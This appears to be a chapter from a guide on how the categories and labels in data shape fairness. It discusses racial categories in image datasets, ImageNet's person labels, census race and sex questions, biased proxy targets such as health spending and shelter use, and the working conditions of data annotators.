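Race categories varied widely between databases. One had only "Caucasian" and "Moroccan", while another had "White", "Asian", "Black" and "Indian". In a third, MORPH, 33 people were labelled with different races in different photographs. The MORPH team settled some cases by majority and others by looking at the pictures until they agreed. They put the rest, who fitted the scheme worst, in "Other", the least informative category, and noted that people of mixed race were difficult to guess.

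Without documentation, nobody outside the team can tell what "Asian" covered or compare error rates across databases. The labels may still be right, since Scheuerman and colleagues did not check the photographs themselves. The few teams that did explain their categories also made debatable choices. Gender Shades, the paper that introduced the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, rejected racial labels as too unstable and used skin type instead, with a dermatologist deciding the final labels. Skin type suits a test of whether cameras and software work on dark skin, but it would not show how the software performs on two groups with similar skin and different features.

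A standard set of racial categories would make results easier to compare, and *One Label, One Billion Faces* (2021) reports that one was emerging across computer vision datasets. Scheuerman and colleagues want more standardised methods, but they also want database makers to describe their own social position and the history of their categories. Agreeing on categories would not by itself make a person's race visible in a photograph.

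### The "person" categories in ImageNet

The image database ImageNet took its concepts from WordNet, so nobody chose its categories one by one. It had 2,832 categories of people, each with photographs found through internet searches and checked by paid workers. ImageNet's makers had already removed the categories that WordNet's definitions marked as offensive, but many other offensive ones remained. *Towards Fairer Datasets* (Yang, Qinami and colleagues, 2019) reviewed every category in the "person" branch for whether the label could cause offence and whether a picture could show it.

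Twelve graduate students in the researchers' department answered the first question. They marked a category unsafe if it was offensive in itself, such as a slur, or sensitive, meaning that it could offend when someone misapplied it, as with religion or sexual orientation. The Art Newspaper (2019) reports 438 offensive and 1,155 sensitive categories. The sensitive categories included "orphan" and "Zen Buddhist". For the second question, online workers rated from 1 to 5 how easily each remaining word called up a mental image, and the researchers kept words with an average of at least 4.

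| Result of the review | Categories | Images |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 1,593 | 600,040 |
| Safe, but hard to show in an image | 1,081 | 443,547 |
| Safe and possible to show | 158 | 133,697 |
| Total | 2,832 | 1,177,284 |

Only about one category in 18 passed both tests. "Vegetarian" and "philanthropist" are harmless words, but nobody can tell from a face whether they apply. Yang and colleagues explain how such categories got pictures anyway. A search for "Bahamian" brings up people in traditional costume because those pictures are distinctive. Workers asked whether such a picture shows a Bahamian tend to say yes, so a model trained on these pictures learns to associate the word with the costume.

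The researchers also trained a model on 143 of the safe categories. It was right 63.8 per cent of the time on those that were easy to picture and 53.0 per cent on the others. But it was right 89 per cent of the time on "ancient" (a person who lived in ancient times), which had scored only 2.5 for ease of picturing. Many of the images in that category showed old objects and some contained no people, so high accuracy doesn't show that a category is sound.

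The method has weaknesses, most of which Yang and colleagues point out. "Daughter" scored a perfect 5, presumably because the workers could picture a daughter, although nothing in a photograph distinguishes one from any other girl or woman. Workers also gave low scores to unfamiliar words. Twelve students at one university cannot settle what is offensive, and the researchers planned to let the public report more categories. They also warned that it may still be wrong to infer a safe label from someone's appearance. The figure of 1,593 is best treated as one group's cautious judgement. Even if it is somewhat too high, clearly nobody had properly reviewed the list for years.

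Other developers had meanwhile copied the word list. Prabhu and Birhane (2020), in *Large Datasets*, found at least 315 of the 1,593 categories, including "bad person" and "mamma's boy", in a collection published by the Chinese company Tencent.

### The American race and ethnicity standards

In Statistical Policy Directive No. 15, the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) defines a minimum set of racial and ethnic categories that all US federal agencies must use. Under the 1997 version, a form first asks whether someone is Hispanic or Latino and then asks for their race. Many Latinos felt that none of the listed races described them. In the 2020 census, 43.5 per cent of those who identified as Hispanic or Latino, more than 23 million people, either gave no race or were classified only as "Some Other Race". This residual category had become one of the main answers, and OMB (2024)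 took these responses as a leading sign that the options no longer matched how people saw themselves.

The revised standard replaces the two questions with one, lets people choose several answers, and accepts a single answer as complete. It also adds "Middle Eastern or North African", a group that agencies had counted as White. The main evidence came from a 2015 Census Bureau test with 1.2 million homes. The bureau contacted about 75,000 of them again to ask how people understood the question. With the combined question, far fewer Hispanic respondents chose "Some Other Race".

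Some Afro-Latinos objected that people would tick only "Hispanic or Latino" on the combined question, which would reduce the count of Afro-Latinos. The 2015 test did not support this, since the two versions gave similar estimates. In later interviews, however, about half of the Afro-Latino participants ticked only "Hispanic or Latino" on the combined question, although they had chosen it along with "Black" when they signed up. The interviews were not designed to produce population estimates, so they don't overturn the test, but they suggest that the objection has some basis. OMB kept the combined question and called for more research. Some commenters also asked OMB to list Armenians, Somalis and Sudanese people under the new category, but it declined because most members of these groups in the test had not chosen it.

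As of December 2026, the new standard is officially in force, but its future is uncertain. OMB (2025) postponed two dates but confirmed that the standard remained in effect, and OMB (2026) gave agencies until March 2027 to submit their plans for adopting it. Agencies now have until September 2029 to change their forms, according to Michigan Public's *Trump officials propose sweeping changes to the census* (2026), and some have already done so. Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Quietly Scraps Plan for Improved Data Collection* (2026) reports that the Census Bureau has gone back to the 1997 categories for its largest survey in 2027.

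The wording may become irrelevant for the census itself. In September 2026, the Census Bureau (2026) proposed to stop asking about race and ethnicity in the 2030 count, which it said should be "colorblind". MALDEF (2026), a Latino civil rights organisation, replied that this would make Latinos less visible. The public had submitted 149,928 comments by the November deadline, according to the campaign site Hands Off Our Census (2026). The plan was still a proposal in early December, and the bureau must send Congress its list of topics by April 2027.

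Some opponents of the 2024 standard object to racial classification itself. Talking Points Memo quotes the Center for Renewing America, a think tank founded by OMB's current director, which calls the standard an apparatus for classifying citizens by race and a foundation for racial targets. No rewording would answer that objection, but research might answer the Afro-Latino objection. A design team that receives complaints about a question needs to know whether changing the question could resolve them.

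### The British argument over sex and gender

The British dispute is about what people are being asked when they choose between "male" and "female". In 2024 the government commissioned the sociologist Alice Sullivan to review how public bodies record sex and gender, and the Sullivan Review published its first report in March 2025. Sullivan found that public bodies used "gender" with several meanings and often combined sex and gender identity in a single question, which made it unclear what the answers measured. She recommended that they collect data on biological sex by default, avoid the word "gender" in that question, and ask about gender identity separately where they need it.

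The case for recording people's sex at birth is partly medical and partly statistical. A trans man whose health record lists him as male may not get an automatic invitation to cervical screening. Researchers who study pay or crime need to measure the same variable every year, and even a few changed records can distort the figures for a small group, such as women convicted of a rare offence.

Trans organisations and some researchers objected. A record of someone's sex at birth can show any member of staff who opens the file that the person is trans, and people who fear this may avoid a service or leave the question blank. Sex at birth is also an imperfect proxy for what a doctor needs to know about a patient who has taken hormones or had surgery. Kevin Guyan had argued more generally in *Queer Data* (2022) that the design of a question helps determine whose lives the resulting statistics include.

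Both sides can accept two separate questions. They disagree about which one a service should ask by default, whether a person may change the answer, and who may see it. In April 2025 the UK Supreme Court ruled that "sex" in the Equality Act 2010 means biological sex, but that ruling does not determine what every form has to ask. It seems better to start with the decision the service has to make. A screening programme could ask who has a cervix. A study of the pay gap needs a stable record of sex, but few people need to see that record beside a name. A housing office only needs to know how a tenant would like to be addressed.

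Separate questions can still produce wrong labels. The 2021 census of England and Wales asked people aged 16 and over whether the gender they identified with was the same as their sex registered at birth. About 262,000 people said no. The sociologist Michael Biggs noticed that this answer was unusually common among people who spoke little English, and argued that many had misunderstood the question. The Office for National Statistics acknowledged that some probably had, and in 2024 the figures lost their status as accredited official statistics. A carefully worded question could mislabel tenants on the south estate in the same way.

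### Comparable categories or local ones

Stable, shared categories let analysts follow a group over time and across services. A city can tell whether its Somali tenants wait longer than those in the next city only if both cities use the same category. Civil rights enforcement depends on such comparisons, and OMB developed its categories in 1977 largely for that reason. People can also want a standard category for their own group. Middle Eastern and North African groups had asked for one for decades, because without it their circumstances were hidden in the figures for white Americans.

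Local categories can fit the people they describe far better than general ones. A database from a Dutch university divided people into "Caucasian" and "Moroccan". Those categories make some sense in the Netherlands, where Moroccans are one of the largest minorities, but they become misleading when someone elsewhere trains software on the data. National categories also go out of date, and never changing them would preserve old racial theories. Benthall and Haynes recount how the US census counted "mulattoes" in 1870 and 1880, added "quadroons" in 1890, dropped both in 1900, and brought "mulatto" back for two censuses before abandoning it in 1930.

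Benthall and Haynes suggest that software could look for groups that live or socialise apart, without using racial labels, and that designers could then make sure a system treats those groups fairly. This might pick up divisions that no form records, such as the one between the two estates. But a court or a community group would find it hard to act on behalf of a group known only as "cluster 4", and the method depends on detailed data about where people live and whom they know.

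Most services can collect local detail and still report totals in shared categories. Under the 2024 US standard, agencies normally collect detailed answers that add up to seven broad categories, but they can apply for an exemption where the detail would cost too much or endanger privacy. A local service could likewise record people's descriptions of themselves in their own words and add a national code for comparison. Somebody has to choose the code for each answer, and the Armenian, Somali and Sudanese cases show that this choice can't be based on geography alone. The people being classified should have a say in the choice, and later analysts should be able to reverse it.

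### A question for the housing office

The designer in the invented housing office wants the visit form to show who needs an interpreter. Her first draft follows the layout of the old form:

> Tenant's first language (officer to complete, tick one): English / Polish / Arabic / Somali / Other

An officer who has no interpreter will guess, perhaps from a surname. Someone who grew up with two languages has to drop one, and a speaker of Tigrinya becomes an "Other", which doesn't help anyone book an interpreter. The draft also asks for the wrong thing. A tenant whose first language is Polish may speak perfect English, while a deaf tenant who reads English well may need a sign language interpreter. The designer rewrites it for the tenant to answer:

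> Which languages can we use when we talk to you? Tick all that suit you: English / Polish / Arabic / Somali / a sign language / another (please write which)
>
> Would you like an interpreter when we visit? Yes / No / Not sure

The office sends the question before the visit, in each of the listed languages, and offers to ask it by phone for people who have difficulty reading. On the caseworkers' screen, "not asked yet" is separate from "no interpreter wanted", so a blank no longer suggests that a tenant is managing well. Before printing the form, the designer tests it with a few tenants from the south estate and asks them to explain the question in their own words. Some may think that an interpreter would cost them money, or that the office will pass their answer to the immigration authorities. If so, the form has to state that the service is free and who will see the answer, and the office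 has to honour both statements.

Asking the new question won't provide an interpreter, and tenants who ask for help and don't get it will have less reason to answer next time. Before she sends out the form, she and the managers should agree on what will happen when a tenant answers "yes."

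## Choosing what a label measures

Even a well-designed form often records only a proxy, such as appointments, for what a service is trying to measure, such as need. Here, Y* is the true state and Y is the recorded label. In the invented housing office, Y* = 1 means that a tenant is in high need, and Y = 1 means that the office has recorded the tenant as being in high need.

Let P(Y | Y*, group) be the probability that a person in a given group whose true state is Y* is recorded as Y. A label is biased when its error rates differ between groups. Comparing Y alone cannot reveal this bias, because a group with more recorded need may really be worse off, and two groups with the same recorded need may still differ if the records miss more people in the worse-off group.

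### A perfect prediction of the wrong thing

Suppose the invented office widens its definition, so that 200 of the 1,000 tenants on each estate are in high need. The data team no longer trusts the officers' labels, so it proposes to count tenants as high need if they had three or more appointments at the office's advice desk in the past year. Nobody outside the high-need group had that many. The desk is on the north estate and has no interpreter, so tenants on the south estate use it less.

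| | North estate | South estate |
|---|---|---|
| Tenants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| In high need (Y* = 1) | 200 | 200 |
| Recorded as in high need (Y = 1) | 160 | 100 |
| Share of high need that the record misses, P(Y = 0 \| Y* = 1, group) | 20% | 50% |

Software that predicted the record perfectly would pick out the same 260 tenants and overlook 40 in the north and 100 in the south. If the office had 130 places and drew lots among the 260, about 80 places would go to the north and 50 to the south. A northern tenant in high need would then have a 40 per cent chance of getting a caseworker, compared with 25 per cent for a southern tenant in high need. More accurate software couldn't narrow this gap, because the predictions would already match the record.

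When nobody gets the label by mistake, the recorded rate equals the true rate multiplied by the share of people in need whom the record catches:

P(Y = 1 | group) = P(Y = 1 | Y* = 1, group) × P(Y* = 1 | group)

For the north this gives 0.16 = 0.8 × 0.2, and for the south 0.10 = 0.5 × 0.2. If the office knew the 0.8 and the 0.5, it could divide by them, find that need is equal and split the places evenly. But its records don't contain those figures, so staff would have to find them out, for instance by visiting a random sample of tenants with an interpreter. Even then they would know how many southern tenants are missing from the record, but not which ones.

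### Health spending as a measure of illness

The best-known real case comes from American hospitals. Many run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Places are expensive, so hospitals use commercial software to find the patients who would benefit most. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines one widely used product at a large academic hospital. The researchers had the software's inputs, its scores and the patients' later outcomes, which is unusual for outsiders.

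The study's main sample, from 2013 to 2015, consisted of 6,079 patients who described themselves as Black and 43,539 who described themselves as White. All had insurance. The software used a patient's insurance claims from one year, but not their race, to predict their total medical spending in the next. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if their scores were in the top 3 per cent. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their own doctors, who considered whether to enrol them.

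Predicting spending was reasonable because insurers record it carefully, sicker people cost more on average, and the programme existed partly to save money. The predictions were about equally accurate for Black and White patients, so anyone testing the software against spending (Y) would have found little wrong. Among the 5 per cent of patients with the highest scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059.

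The researchers then compared the scores with illness, which is much closer to Y*. Among patients at the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. At the same score, Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia. This was because hospitals and insurers spent less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, the difference was $1,801 per year. Black patients made fewer outpatient visits than White patients and more emergency visits. Obermeyer and colleagues point to poorer patients' difficulty getting to a doctor even with insurance, lower trust in the health system, and how doctors treat Black patients.

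A count of chronic conditions includes only those that someone has diagnosed. If Black patients see doctors less often, the count probably misses more of their illnesses, and the true gap may be wider than the measured one.

To estimate how much the bias mattered, the researchers ran a simulation that compared White patients just above the threshold for automatic selection with Black patients just below it. Whenever the Black patient had more chronic conditions, the researchers swapped the two, and they repeated this until patients on either side of the threshold were equally ill. The share of Black patients in the selected group rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. Hospitals could not simply adopt this method, because it relies on illnesses that doctors recorded during the year the software was meant to predict.

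In a more practical test, the researchers trained three new models on the hospital's data using the same method, changing only the target. They then looked at the 3 per cent of patients each model ranked highest.

| What the model predicted | Share of Black patients in the top 3% | Share of all spending in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total spending | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
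| Avoidable spending (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of spending nearly doubled the share of Black patients. The patients identified this way also accounted for less of the spending, so a hospital that mainly wants to save money has a reason to prefer the old target. The choice depends on the programme's purpose, which managers can discuss without understanding the software.

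Doctors corrected very little of the bias. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2 per cent were Black. Random selection among patients with similar scores would have produced 18.3 per cent, and chance could easily explain the difference.

When the researchers told the manufacturer, it repeated the analysis on its own data for 3.7 million insured patients and got the same result. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than White patients. The two teams then replaced future spending with an index that combined health and spending, which cut the excess by 84 per cent, to 7,758. They tested this change on past data, and the researchers described a wider correction as a goal for a later version. Since then, other researchers have tested how much damage biased labels do in different fields, and public agencies that ration housing have had to choose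 their own targets.

### Homelessness and the use of shelters

*Preventing Eviction-Caused Homelessness through ML-Informed Distribution of Rental Assistance* (Vajiac, Frey and colleagues, 2024) describes a model, developed with Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, for tenants facing eviction. Each month it would list the 100 tenants most likely to use homelessness services, such as shelters, within 12 months. Here Y* is homelessness and Y is the use of homelessness services. A family sleeping at a friend's home or a person sleeping in a car counts as housed if they never contact a service.

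Vajiac and colleagues acknowledge this but think the error is modest in their county. They note that 83 per cent of the homeless people staff counted there on a single day were in shelters, and that any 12-month period includes a winter, when more people come indoors. They expect a larger error in warm places such as Los Angeles. The 83 per cent figure is probably too high, though, because a single-day count is likely to miss people staying with friends.

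People who avoid shelters could also lose out both when the model scores them and when its accuracy is checked. Past use of homelessness services was among the strongest predictors, so someone who has always stayed with relatives has no service history to raise their score. If they become homeless again and return to relatives, their low score will look correct because the data won't show that they were homeless. The model identified 55 per cent of people who returned to homelessness but only 4 per cent of those who became homeless for the first time, who made up about half the total.

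The county has used another tool since August 2020 to decide who gets supported housing. It gives each applicant a score from 1 to 10, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Housing Assessment* (2026). Until a recent update, the score combined predictions of three events in the following year: a mental health hospital stay, four or more emergency room visits, and at least one booking into the county jail. The county treats these as signs of the harm a person may suffer without a home. But the old score barely predicted homelessness itself. If one person later became homeless and another did not, it ranked the first higher only 54 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

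The update adds any shelter use or contact with street outreach workers, which now provides half the score, and the figure rises to 68 per cent. The update also moves housing from women to men. Among single people with the top score, the share of women falls from 30 to 23 per cent, while the racial shares barely change. The county attributes this to men's higher recorded risk of homelessness, which is 38 per cent, compared with 26 per cent for women. If women more often stay with friends, or with a violent partner, part of that difference comes from what gets recorded rather than from a lower need for a home.

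The county was careful with its data in two other ways. It has records of hospital stays and emergency visits only for people on Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes, so it trained those two predictions on Medicaid members alone rather than wrongly treating everyone else as healthy. It also excluded past applicants who had received housing, because housing may have prevented the events that would have shown their need. To compensate, it gave more weight to the remaining applicants who resembled those it had excluded.

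The label "any homelessness" counts one night in a shelter the same as a year. In an April policy brief, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2026) argues that giving a home to someone who would have left the shelter within weeks does nothing to reduce homelessness. The county's *Predicting and Reducing Homelessness in Allegheny County* reports that most shelter residents do leave within weeks, and it presents a newer model that predicts who will stay for a long time. A service should probably prefer long stays as its target if it wants to reduce the number of homeless people, but not if it wants to spare families even a single night in a shelter.

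### Which flaws in training data do the most damage

The usual advice to organisations that worry about bias is to collect more data about under-represented groups. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, tested whether this deals with the worst problem. They damaged the training data in seven datasets that researchers often use to study fairness. In some runs they removed members of the disadvantaged group. In others they kept everyone but changed some of that group's favourable labels to unfavourable ones, so that, for example, a person with a high income appeared to have a low one. They left the test data unchanged and repeated each run ten times.

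The main measure is the gap between two groups in how often the model gives a favourable label to people whose original label is favourable. A gap of 0.20 means that, of every 100 such people in each group, the model gives a favourable label to 20 more in the advantaged group. The table gives average gaps for the simplest model on the tabular data and for image-recognition models on the two sets of medical images. Its last column shows how well a person's group can be predicted from the other features, from 0.5 (no better than guessing) to 1 (perfectly).

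| Prediction and disadvantaged group | Undamaged | Group removed | 20% of labels changed | All changed | Features reveal group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High income, women | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.55 | 0.93 |
| High income, unmarried people | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.63 | 0.99 |
| No reoffending, Black defendants | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.69 |
| Low violent crime, non-white communities | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.67 | 0.98 |
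| Employment, non-white people | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.68 |
| Good credit, people aged 25 or under | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.79 |
| Disease on chest X-rays, women | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.48 | 1.00 |
| Skin condition, people with dark skin | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.89 |

Removing a whole group from the training data usually changed the gap very little, while wrong labels often widened it a great deal. Wrong labels widened it most where other features revealed the group, because a model can then apply the error to that group alone. Where the features reveal less, the model spreads the error over everyone, and the gap stays smaller partly because the advantaged group does worse too.

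Ceccon and colleagues also suggest that if a group's labels are even slightly biased, the group may be better off left out of the training data. The evidence for this is weak. With 20 per cent of labels changed, leaving the group out narrowed the gap in six of the eight comparisons, but in five of those six the improvement was smaller than the normal variation between runs. The researchers warn against using their results as an excuse to neglect inclusion, and recommend saving scarce, well-labelled data about disadvantaged groups for testing.

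The experiments also treat the original labels as correct, although the reoffending data, for instance, rely on official records. They therefore show the effect of adding errors but don't measure how many the data already contained.

To help organisations find such problems, Ceccon and colleagues propose a "data bias profile" of three numbers, which measure how far the groups differ in size, how much harder it is to predict the disadvantaged group's labels, and how well other features reveal group membership. The profile has no threshold for "too much" bias, and it cannot distinguish biased labels from a real difference between groups. It might also miss the problem at the advice desk. The researchers changed labels at random, which makes them harder to predict, but a missing interpreter produces regular errors that software could predict easily. Ceccon and colleagues' advice to practitioners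 to find and compare several possible targets, as the hospital researchers did, seems more useful at this stage.

### Questions to ask about a proposed measure

Social scientists have long had to measure things they cannot see, such as intelligence or social class. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, adapt their methods to software. They call the thing of interest a construct, and ask whether a measure of it is reliable (does it give the same result again?) and valid (does it measure the right thing?). A designer can put their tests to a data team as eight questions:

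1. Would the same person get the same label next week if nothing had changed? Britain's Universal Credit counted earnings over a rolling month, so two monthly salaries could fall into one period and make a claimant look twice as well paid. Trying different start dates would have exposed this.
2. Do the results look plausible to people who know the service? One experienced New York teacher scored 6 out of 100 for effectiveness one year and 96 the next. A plausible result proves little by itself, since the hospital's scores would have looked plausible too.
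3. What do we mean by the word, and what does the record add or leave out? COMPAS, a tool used in American courts, defines reoffending as a new arrest within two years. That includes false arrests, omits crimes that lead to no arrest, and depends on where police patrol.
4. Does the measure agree with another one that we have good reason to trust? Two scores that both rely on arrests will agree with each other and may share the same error.
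5. Does it follow something that it shouldn't? Appointments at the advice desk depend on how close a tenant lives and how well they speak English.
6. Does it predict other things that ought to go with the construct? Black and White patients with similar predicted spending should have been about equally ill, and they were not.
7. Does it fit what we already know about the subject? If losing a job puts tenants in greater need, a measure of need should usually rise afterwards.
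8. What will happen once people act on it? If appointments at the desk lead to a caseworker, some tenants will book more of them.

Jacobs and Wallach stress that validity is a matter of degree. The designer can discuss the third and eighth questions with managers and tenants before looking at any data. Most of the others need data, and the sixth needs information that wasn't used in the measure, which is often the hardest to get. The hospital researchers could link the scores to laboratory results, but a housing office may hold nothing comparable.

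### Whether an imperfect measure still beats judgement

Without a score, officials still have to choose, and their choices can be worse than those made with a flawed score. Before Allegheny County had a tool for its mental health housing, staff used rules and "gut instinct", according to its Department of Human Services. People at lower risk got homes before people at higher risk, and 53 per cent of applicants never received a service. An interview questionnaire may be no better. *Algorithm-Assisted Decision Making and Racial Disparities in Housing* (2024) cites research that found that the VI-SPDAT, the most common American questionnaire for homeless people, was poorly validated and racially biased. In the rental assistance study, about 20 of the 100 tenants on the model's list later used homelessness services, compared with 3 of the 100 who had waited longest since a court allowed their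 eviction.

That last comparison uses the same incomplete record to train the model and to judge it. Randomised trials in child protection provide stronger evidence. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) gave some workers a risk score while they decided which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. In their trial, which had 4,681 observations, access to the score cut hospital admissions for child injuries by 29 per cent and reduced the agency's surveillance of Black children. Hospital admissions are a better check than the agency's files because they don't depend on the agency's decision to investigate.

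Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, followed 4,752 referrals in Northampton County. Supervisors who had a risk score directed more services and foster placements to the children at highest predicted risk. Later referrals for maltreatment fell, and the researchers found no evidence that racial disparities grew. Referrals are a weaker measure of maltreatment, because they depend on somebody noticing a child and making a report.

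People made the final decision in both trials, so the results provide little evidence about letting a score decide alone. Fogliato and De-Arteaga (2022) found that when staff used a score in child-welfare screening, disparities were much smaller than they would have been if the algorithm had decided alone, but no smaller than before the tool was introduced. By contrast, the hospital's doctors barely corrected their score, so an organisation can't assume that its staff will catch the errors in a proxy.

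The trials are a good reason not to reject every imperfect measure, but they don't justify keeping a bad one when a better one is available. The hospital, for example, could have predicted illness from data it already had. The invented housing office should likewise compare the officers' labels, the desk appointments, and perhaps a short needs interview in the tenant's own language. The designer asks staff who haven't seen the records to interview 200 randomly chosen tenants on each estate. They can expect to meet about 40 people in high need on each one, enough to show whether a record misses far more of them in the south.

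## How paid annotation work shapes labels

The 400 interviews would let the invented housing office compare its records, but training a model usually takes thousands of labelled examples. Suppose the office has 6,000 old visit notes, and its data team proposes paying an outside firm to mark each one "high need" or "not high need". Many organisations buy annotation this way. In *Engineered precarities* (2026), the German development agency GIZ describes the people who prepare data for AI and remove toxic posts from social media as a growing and largely hidden workforce.

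A client can hire these data workers through an outsourcing firm or a crowdsourcing platform. An outsourcing firm has managers, who deal with the client and supervise the annotators. A platform splits the work into small tasks for people at home and leaves most of the supervision to software. Miceli and Posada (2022), in *The Data-Production Dispositif*, interviewed eight machine learning practitioners who had used both. All of them said that platforms were cheaper and that outsourcing firms delivered better data, because the same team usually stayed with a project and could pass feedback to the client. ("Dispositif" is Michel Foucault's word for the network of ideas, habits and objects that makes a way of doing things seem normal.)

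### From the client's brief to the finished dataset

The client writes a brief, which lists the labels and usually adds definitions and examples. At an outsourcing firm, a manager receives the brief, picks a team and calls a meeting to explain it. A quality analyst at an Argentine firm told Miceli and Posada that these meetings were for "criteria alignment", so that everyone would think the same way. The annotators then open a labelling tool, where the client's labels appear in a drop-down menu. Most tools don't let them add their own labels. Reviewers correct the results, and a quality department turns the corrections into scores, which the firm sometimes shares with the client.

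Questions go up through the same hierarchy. At the Argentine firm, annotators took a doubtful case to a reviewer, who could take it to the team leader, then to the quality department and finally to the client, whose answer settled the matter. Managers at several firms defined quality as giving clients what they expect. An engineer at a German company that buys labelled images similarly said, "Noise is what doesn't fit your guidelines." He explained that the guidelines came from what his company's customers wanted.

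On the platforms, software checks the work. Miceli and Posada describe three tests:

- The software shows a worker the same item again later and treats a different answer as spam.
- It mixes in items that already have an approved label and counts any other answer as a mistake.
- It compares workers with one another and takes the most common answer as correct.

Quality checks reward workers for agreeing with their own earlier answers, the client's answers or the majority's. A worker who notices a mistake in the instructions lowers her score if she acts on it. Workers also share guides that help them stay close to the majority, so their agreement is weaker evidence that a label is correct than it appears. Ten workers who follow the same guide may all give the same answer because of one person's opinion.

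### Three annotation projects in Buenos Aires and Sofia

In *Between Subjectivity and Imposition*, Miceli, Schuessler and Yang (2020) report on several weeks they spent observing this process at two annotation companies in the summer of 2019. Their 24 interviews also included managers of annotation firms in Iraq, Kenya and India and staff at a computer vision company in Berlin. Both of the companies they observed practised "impact sourcing", which means hiring people from poor or vulnerable groups and selling their work at low prices.

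The Buenos Aires office had about 200 data workers, mostly young people from very poor neighbourhoods. They had a regular salary and benefits, which is rare in this industry, but earned only $1.70 an hour. That was the legal minimum, and it left them far below the poverty line in a year when prices rose by about 54 per cent. The smaller company in Sofia used about 60 freelancers, all refugees or migrants from the Middle East, and paid them per picture or annotation. Most were satisfied with the pay and flexible hours, though many wanted steadier work.

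The Sofia team labelled photographs of damaged cars for a Spanish client. Annotators chose the damaged part from a list, outlined the damage, and classified its type and severity. Ali, who ran the project day to day, did not know what the client would do with the labels. Eva, the company's founder, believed the client was developing an app for insurance claims. When annotators judged the same kind of damage differently, Ali called them into the office to work through examples together. Eva described the aim as "the standardization of everyone's understanding". If she was right about the app, the payment on a driver's claim might depend on how these annotators had learned to tell a light scratch from a severe one.

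In one unusual project, the client gave the Buenos Aires team no categories. A large local company was choosing a firm to count and classify vehicles entering a petrol station, and it gave several annotation firms the same test. The team began with cars, buses, trucks, motorcycles and vans, and later added pick-ups, SUVs and semi-trucks. They wondered whether an SUV was a car and whether an ambulance needed its own category. Nati, the quality analyst, said they tried to guess what the client would value most. To save time, each annotator counted only one type of vehicle, which made the counts hard to check. Nati thought the client would refuse to pay for a second count.

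The third project, again in Sofia, was for a company developing face recognition for mobile phones. Annotators drew a box around every face in a set of private-looking photographs, then labelled each person's sex, age and ethnicity. The age bands shared boundaries, so a two-year-old fitted both "baby" and "boy or girl". The ethnic categories were Caucasian, Chinese, Indian, Japanese, Korean, Latino and "Afroamerican". The client did not include a separate category for people from the Middle East, such as the annotators themselves.

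The annotators nevertheless told the researchers that the work was easy. When asked how he could tell that someone was over 65, Ali zoomed in on the skin around the eyes, where the researcher could barely see any wrinkles. He added that nobody had come to him with a question about this project. Eva considered the project one of the company's most controversial, but doubted that clients would spend time or money on such concerns. An intern assessing the company's social impact suspected that clients would rather hire a firm "that doesn't ask too many questions".

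### Symbolic power, or why the labels seemed obvious

Miceli and colleagues use Bourdieu's idea of symbolic power to explain Ali's confidence. Symbolic power is the authority to impose categories, and it works when people accept someone's right to classify and no longer notice that the categories could have been different. Bourdieu calls such categories arbitrary, meaning that they depend on the interests of whoever gets to choose them, not that they are random. The face project's client presumably had some reason to separate Korean from Japanese faces and to put every Indian face in one category, but the annotators never heard it and did not ask.

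The annotators took both the labels and the client's right to decide for granted. Elisabeth, a reviewer in Buenos Aires, recalled being certain of her interpretation on one project until the client rejected it. She concluded that she had been wrong all along. In the petrol station project, the client left the choice of categories to the team, but the team still tried to work out which ones the client would have chosen.

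What the researchers heard may have other explanations. Eva had proposed the interviewees in Sofia, and many spoke limited English, so some may have had doubts they could not or did not want to express. "Easy" may also have meant only that the instructions were enough to finish the job. Annotators at both companies liked clear instructions and short lists because their deadlines were tight.

Annotators can follow an instruction without believing in it. Symbolic power, as Bourdieu understood it, requires people to accept the categories as natural, but annotators who think the categories are absurd can produce the same labels because they fear losing their jobs. Miceli and Posada later interviewed several such people in Venezuela. A client can use questions and examples to prompt annotators who don't see a problem, but if they see it and are afraid to mention it, the client first has to make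 it safe for them to object.

### Instructions that leave no room for doubt

For their later study, Miceli and Posada collected 210 instruction documents and conducted 55 interviews between 2019 and 2021. They combined fieldwork at the Argentine firm with interviews of workers on three platforms in Venezuela. Many of the platform tasks offered only two labels. Some appeared to offer a third, but it was not for doubtful cases.

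| Task | What the client allowed | What it left out |
|---|---|---|
| Label the gender of a face | "Male", "female", or "other" if the box contained no face | Anyone whose gender the annotator could not judge |
| Label the race of a face | One of five categories, or "ambiguous" if the annotator could not identify a race | A second category for people of mixed race |
| Interpret a search query | The most common meaning, unless there was a compelling reason to consider another | Most of the less common meanings |
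| Mark people in street scenes | "Pedestrian", including people who were sitting | People lying on benches or on the ground |

In the last case, the client later noticed the gap and added a label for people lying down. Developers use many street scenes like this to train self-driving cars, so the omission could have been deadly for someone who sleeps outdoors. Personal prejudice is an unlikely cause, since even the most careful annotator could not choose a label that was missing from the menu.

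Other instructions limited what counted as offensive. Gonzalo, a Venezuelan worker, said that a client would not consider a sentence like "kick the latinos out" hateful, although a Latino reader would. Miceli and Posada found a task in which the client told workers not to treat an antisemitic cartoon as racist. Many tasks relied on the groups that American law protects, and Miceli and Posada suspect that clients were mainly trying to reduce their legal risk. Workers in Latin America had to apply these categories even when the categories made little sense to them.

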